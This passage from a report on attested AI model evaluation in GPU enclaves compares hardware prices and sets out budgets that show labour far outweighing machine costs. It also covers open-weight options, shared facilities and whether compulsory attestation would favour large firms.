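| One H200 | $3.50 (Phala) | $2.43 to $10.60 (various) |
| Eight H200s | $28.00 (Phala) | $86.76 (Google) |

The last row shows how much prices depend on the supplier. Eight confidential GPUs from Phala cost a third as much as eight ordinary ones from Google. Phala is a much smaller company, though, and the parties would have to decide whether they trust it to guard the machine against physical attacks.

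### Two budgets

Suppose a small group wants an attested score for an open model that fits on one GPU. It rents an H100 from Microsoft for a test that would take ten hours on an ordinary machine, and plans for a slowdown of 20%. A larger project tests a model with 744 billion parameters on eight H200s, which would normally take 24 hours. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a slowdown of about 7% for a model of that size on that hardware. The hours, staff days and day rate in the table are assumptions that a group can replace with its own figures.

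| | Small open model, one H100 | 744 billion parameters, eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Price × hours × slowdown | $6.98 × 10 × 1.20 | $28.00 × 24 × 1.07 |
| **Machine cost** | **$84** | **$719** |
| Building the image, matching drivers and firmware | 5 days | 15 days |
| Attestation policy and key brokers | 4 days | 8 days |
| Code review | 2 days | 20 days |
| Legal agreements | 1 day | 12 days |
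| Rehearsal, test and write-up | 3 days | 5 days |
| **Labour at $800 a day** | **$12,000** | **$48,000** |
| **Total** | **$12,084** | **$48,719** |

The machine accounts for less than 2% of either total. If the small group had the worst slowdown measured, 64%, it would pay another $31. Its machine would have to run continuously for two months to cost as much as the labour. Even if the estimate of staff time were ten times too high, labour would still make up more than 90% of the small group's costs.

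The second budget assumes the weights take one byte per parameter. At two bytes they need 1.488 TB, and eight H200s have only about 1.13 TB. The model commitment therefore has to cover the 8-bit version, and the score applies to that version. If the evaluator also wants to capture activations, which made the model nearly five times slower in Pour Demain's trial, the machine would cost about $3,300.

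If the weights are secret, their owner may insist on Blackwell GPUs, because they encrypt traffic between GPUs. Phala charges $3.80 an hour for a B200. If the company rents B200s in groups of eight, the hourly price would rise by only 9%.

Most of the labour is a one-time cost. If the small group tests its next model with the same image and needs only the three days for the rehearsal, test and write-up, the second score costs about $2,500. A company that tests a new version every month soon recovers its investment, but a group that releases one model a year may have to redo much of the work because the drivers and firmware have changed.

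### Where the staff days go

Few people know both machine learning and enclaves. When Biderman and colleagues built their private chat service, they found no ready-made code for protecting the whole route from a laptop to a cloud GPU. They wrote a prototype and warned others not to use it in production without a security audit. Choosing an enclave that covers a whole virtual machine, such as TDX, saves some work. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, where a program can slow down badly if the compatibility layer doesn't fully support one of its requests to the operating system. TDX can also be faster. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, trained small image models on CPUs and found that TDX added about 13% to 25% to the running time, while SGX with encrypted connections roughly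 doubled it.

Matching the software to the hardware takes time too. In Google's guide, the user logs in to the running machine, installs a suitable driver, turns on encryption between the driver and the GPU, and restarts. Nobody should be able to log in to an evaluation enclave, so the group has to build these steps into the image beforehand. Small mistakes in the settings can also slow the enclave considerably. In one CPU test by Chrapek and colleagues, a memory option meant to speed up machine learning raised the enclave's overhead from about 5% to 42%.

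The image also has to be reproducible, which is harder for an AI stack because it combines a driver, NVIDIA's libraries, PyTorch and an inference program, each with its own versions. The fastest set-up may be the hardest to reproduce, because in mid-2026 the patches that remove most of the slowdown were not yet standard in inference programs. A lab that wanted them had to build a non-standard version, which outsiders then had to rebuild and review. The small group would do better to use a standard release and accept the slowdown, which costs it a few dollars.

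Faults are also harder to find inside the enclave, because confidential mode switches off the GPU's debugging tools. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU's timers can return negative values. They also found that earlier jobs can leave a GPU in a bad state. An early test suggested a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, and they recommend restarting the machine before each measurement. A group should get everything working on an ordinary machine and move it into the enclave only for the last steps.

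Models too large for one server are even harder to evaluate this way. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through both machines' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for this route, compared with 40 GB per second on ordinary machines, and say that encrypting the network connection can add up to 90% overhead. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves, TDISP, could eventually restore the direct route, but it needs hardware and driver support that Asad and Grunseid did not yet have. Trask and colleagues describe tests across many machines as future work. A small lab is unlikely to train a model that needs more than eight GPUs, but a small evaluator may well want to test one.

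Attested evaluation depends on a few companies, since the confidential GPUs in these studies all come from NVIDIA and the processors from Intel or AMD. Older GPUs such as the A100, which small labs often use because they are cheap, don't support confidential mode. A lab that owns only A100s would have to rent other hardware to get an attested score. Prices can also change at short notice. Google waived NVIDIA's licence fee for its RTX PRO 6000 machines only during the preview period.

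A group with a very small model could avoid GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential GPU can cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave when it handles only one or a few requests at a time, but that the CPU's advantage disappears at 128 requests. By contrast, the Nitro prototype by Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues was far more expensive per token than a GPU, but it had only four CPU cores and used llama.cpp, which was slower than Intel's own software in the Zurich comparison. A GPU is usually the better choice for an evaluator who can send 1,000 questions in large batches.

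### Lawyers and code reviewers

The budgets partly support Trask and colleagues' view that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, since labour costs far more than the slowdown. But Google had experienced engineers and its own cloud platform, and the parties accepted a set-up that left some of the hardest engineering undone. A small lab without such staff may well spend more time on drivers and builds than on contracts.

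The amount of legal work also depends on how sensitive the material is. Google and AVERI had to agree on how to protect secret weights, secret prompts about weapons, and the model's answers to them. Two universities testing an open model might need only a short email. Code review is harder to shorten, because a reviewer has to consider every way the program could leak the questions. An additional outside review like the 100-day one of Google's private AI service would cost $80,000 at the rate in the budgets, and security consultants usually charge more.

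If evaluators reused a standard contract and test program, lawyers and reviewers would only have to check the changes. Trask and colleagues hope for automatic checks that eventually need almost no human effort.

### What open-weight groups can skip

A group that publishes its weights doesn't face the original deadlock, because the evaluator can download the model and test it privately. The parties therefore don't need a key broker for the weights, a check for hidden inference code or limits on exporting activations.

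An evaluator without enough GPUs has to rent some, and the host could then read the questions. An enclave can prevent this. The arrangement is much simpler than before because there is only one secret file and one key broker, and the evaluator can write the whole policy itself.

The group may still need proof of which weights produced a score. If the questions are public, it can publish the model's root, the test code and the settings so that anyone can repeat the test. If the questions are private, outsiders have to rely on the evaluator, which might have downloaded the wrong version or a quantized copy. An attested run would link the score to the published root. A cheaper alternative is for the evaluator to share its questions with a second evaluator, trusted by both sides, which repeats the test. This costs no more than running the model again, but it puts the questions in two places.

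The group may also want to know whether companies that host its model serve it unchanged. A host that quantizes the weights or adds its own system prompt can make the model look worse, and users will probably blame the group. The statistical audits of Mei and colleagues are cheap but often miss quantized copies. A host that serves the model from an enclave can give customers much stronger evidence, though the model will run somewhat slower. If the group's licence lets anyone run the model, the group cannot force hosts to use enclaves, but it can recommend those that do.

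### Cheaper ways to get the same evidence

Managed services can take over much of the engineering. Tinfoil, which supplied the platform for Pour Demain's trial, runs customers' containers in enclaves it has already set up, and Google's Confidential Space does something similar. Customers have to trust the provider's image, so they should ask whether outsiders can rebuild it and check the attestation reports without the provider's software. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reports that Confidential Space customers can now have Intel's service verify the reports. An evaluator in AVERI's position could use this to avoid relying on Google to verify the reports when evaluating a Google model.

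Universities or governments could also run shared facilities. Suppose a national laboratory buys a few machines that support confidential computing, and its staff spend 60 days building an image, writing policies and arranging an outside review. If 20 groups use the result, each one's share of the work is three days. The laboratory could also serve as the neutral host and publish a list of its chips. But a facility that holds many secret models and tests would attract attackers, and an AI lab might not want its own government to control the machine.

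Open-source tools also spread the costs. PySyft handles code approval, Trustee releases keys and vllm-lens captures activations, all without a licence fee. Chrapek and colleagues have also published their configurations. Someone still has to install, update and check free software, and the flaw in older versions of PySyft shows that even popular tools need security reviews. Paying for one public review of a common test program would probably help small labs more than subsidising their GPU time.

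The largest saving comes from not demanding the same proof for every test. A possible scale looks like this:

| Test | Reasonable proof | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, public questions | Published root, code and settings, so that others can repeat the test | A day or two of documentation |
| Open weights, private questions | A test by the evaluator on its own machines, repeated by a second evaluator if people doubt the score | GPU time |
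| Open weights served by a host | Regular statistical audits, with an attested service for sensitive uses | Cents per audit, or some loss of speed |
| Secret weights, ordinary benchmark | A managed enclave, with each side checking the attestation report | Several staff days |
| Secret weights, test for dangerous abilities | A neutral host, separate verifiers and an outside review of the software | Tens of thousands of dollars or more |

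Most of this cost comes from keeping the weights secret, so a small company with a secret model has higher costs than a large one that publishes its weights.

### Would compulsory attestation favour large firms?

A law requiring attested evaluations could strengthen the companies that already dominate the field. The larger of the two budgets is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 16% of the budget of a group that spends $300,000. Large firms also have the specialists. Google and Microsoft rent out the machines, so a start-up might have to pay a competitor to get its evaluations attested. In the worst case, small groups would stop publishing evaluations because they couldn't meet the standard.

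An exemption for small developers, like the revenue threshold in the Illinois audit law, would remove most of the burden. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small company could release a model with serious hacking abilities. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the risk better, although somebody would then have to test the model against it. A cheap first test without attestation could do that, and only models that come close to the threshold would need an attested test.

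Attestation could also help small organisations. A well-known company can expect many people to believe the scores it publishes, while an unknown lab with an equally good model may not be trusted. A signed record that anyone can check would make the lab's reputation less important. Small evaluators might gain even more. Trask and colleagues observe that access to frontier weights goes mostly to people with close ties to a developer, such as its employees. A standard enclave would let an outside group test such a model without first building that relationship.

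This benefit depends on small groups being able to afford the enclave, so the wording of a law would matter. A law that required a particular chip or cloud service would protect the companies that sell it. If the law instead specified what a developer has to prove, such as which weights produced a score, an open-weight group could comply by publishing its model and letting others repeat the test. Only developers that keep their weights secret would then have to pay for an enclave.
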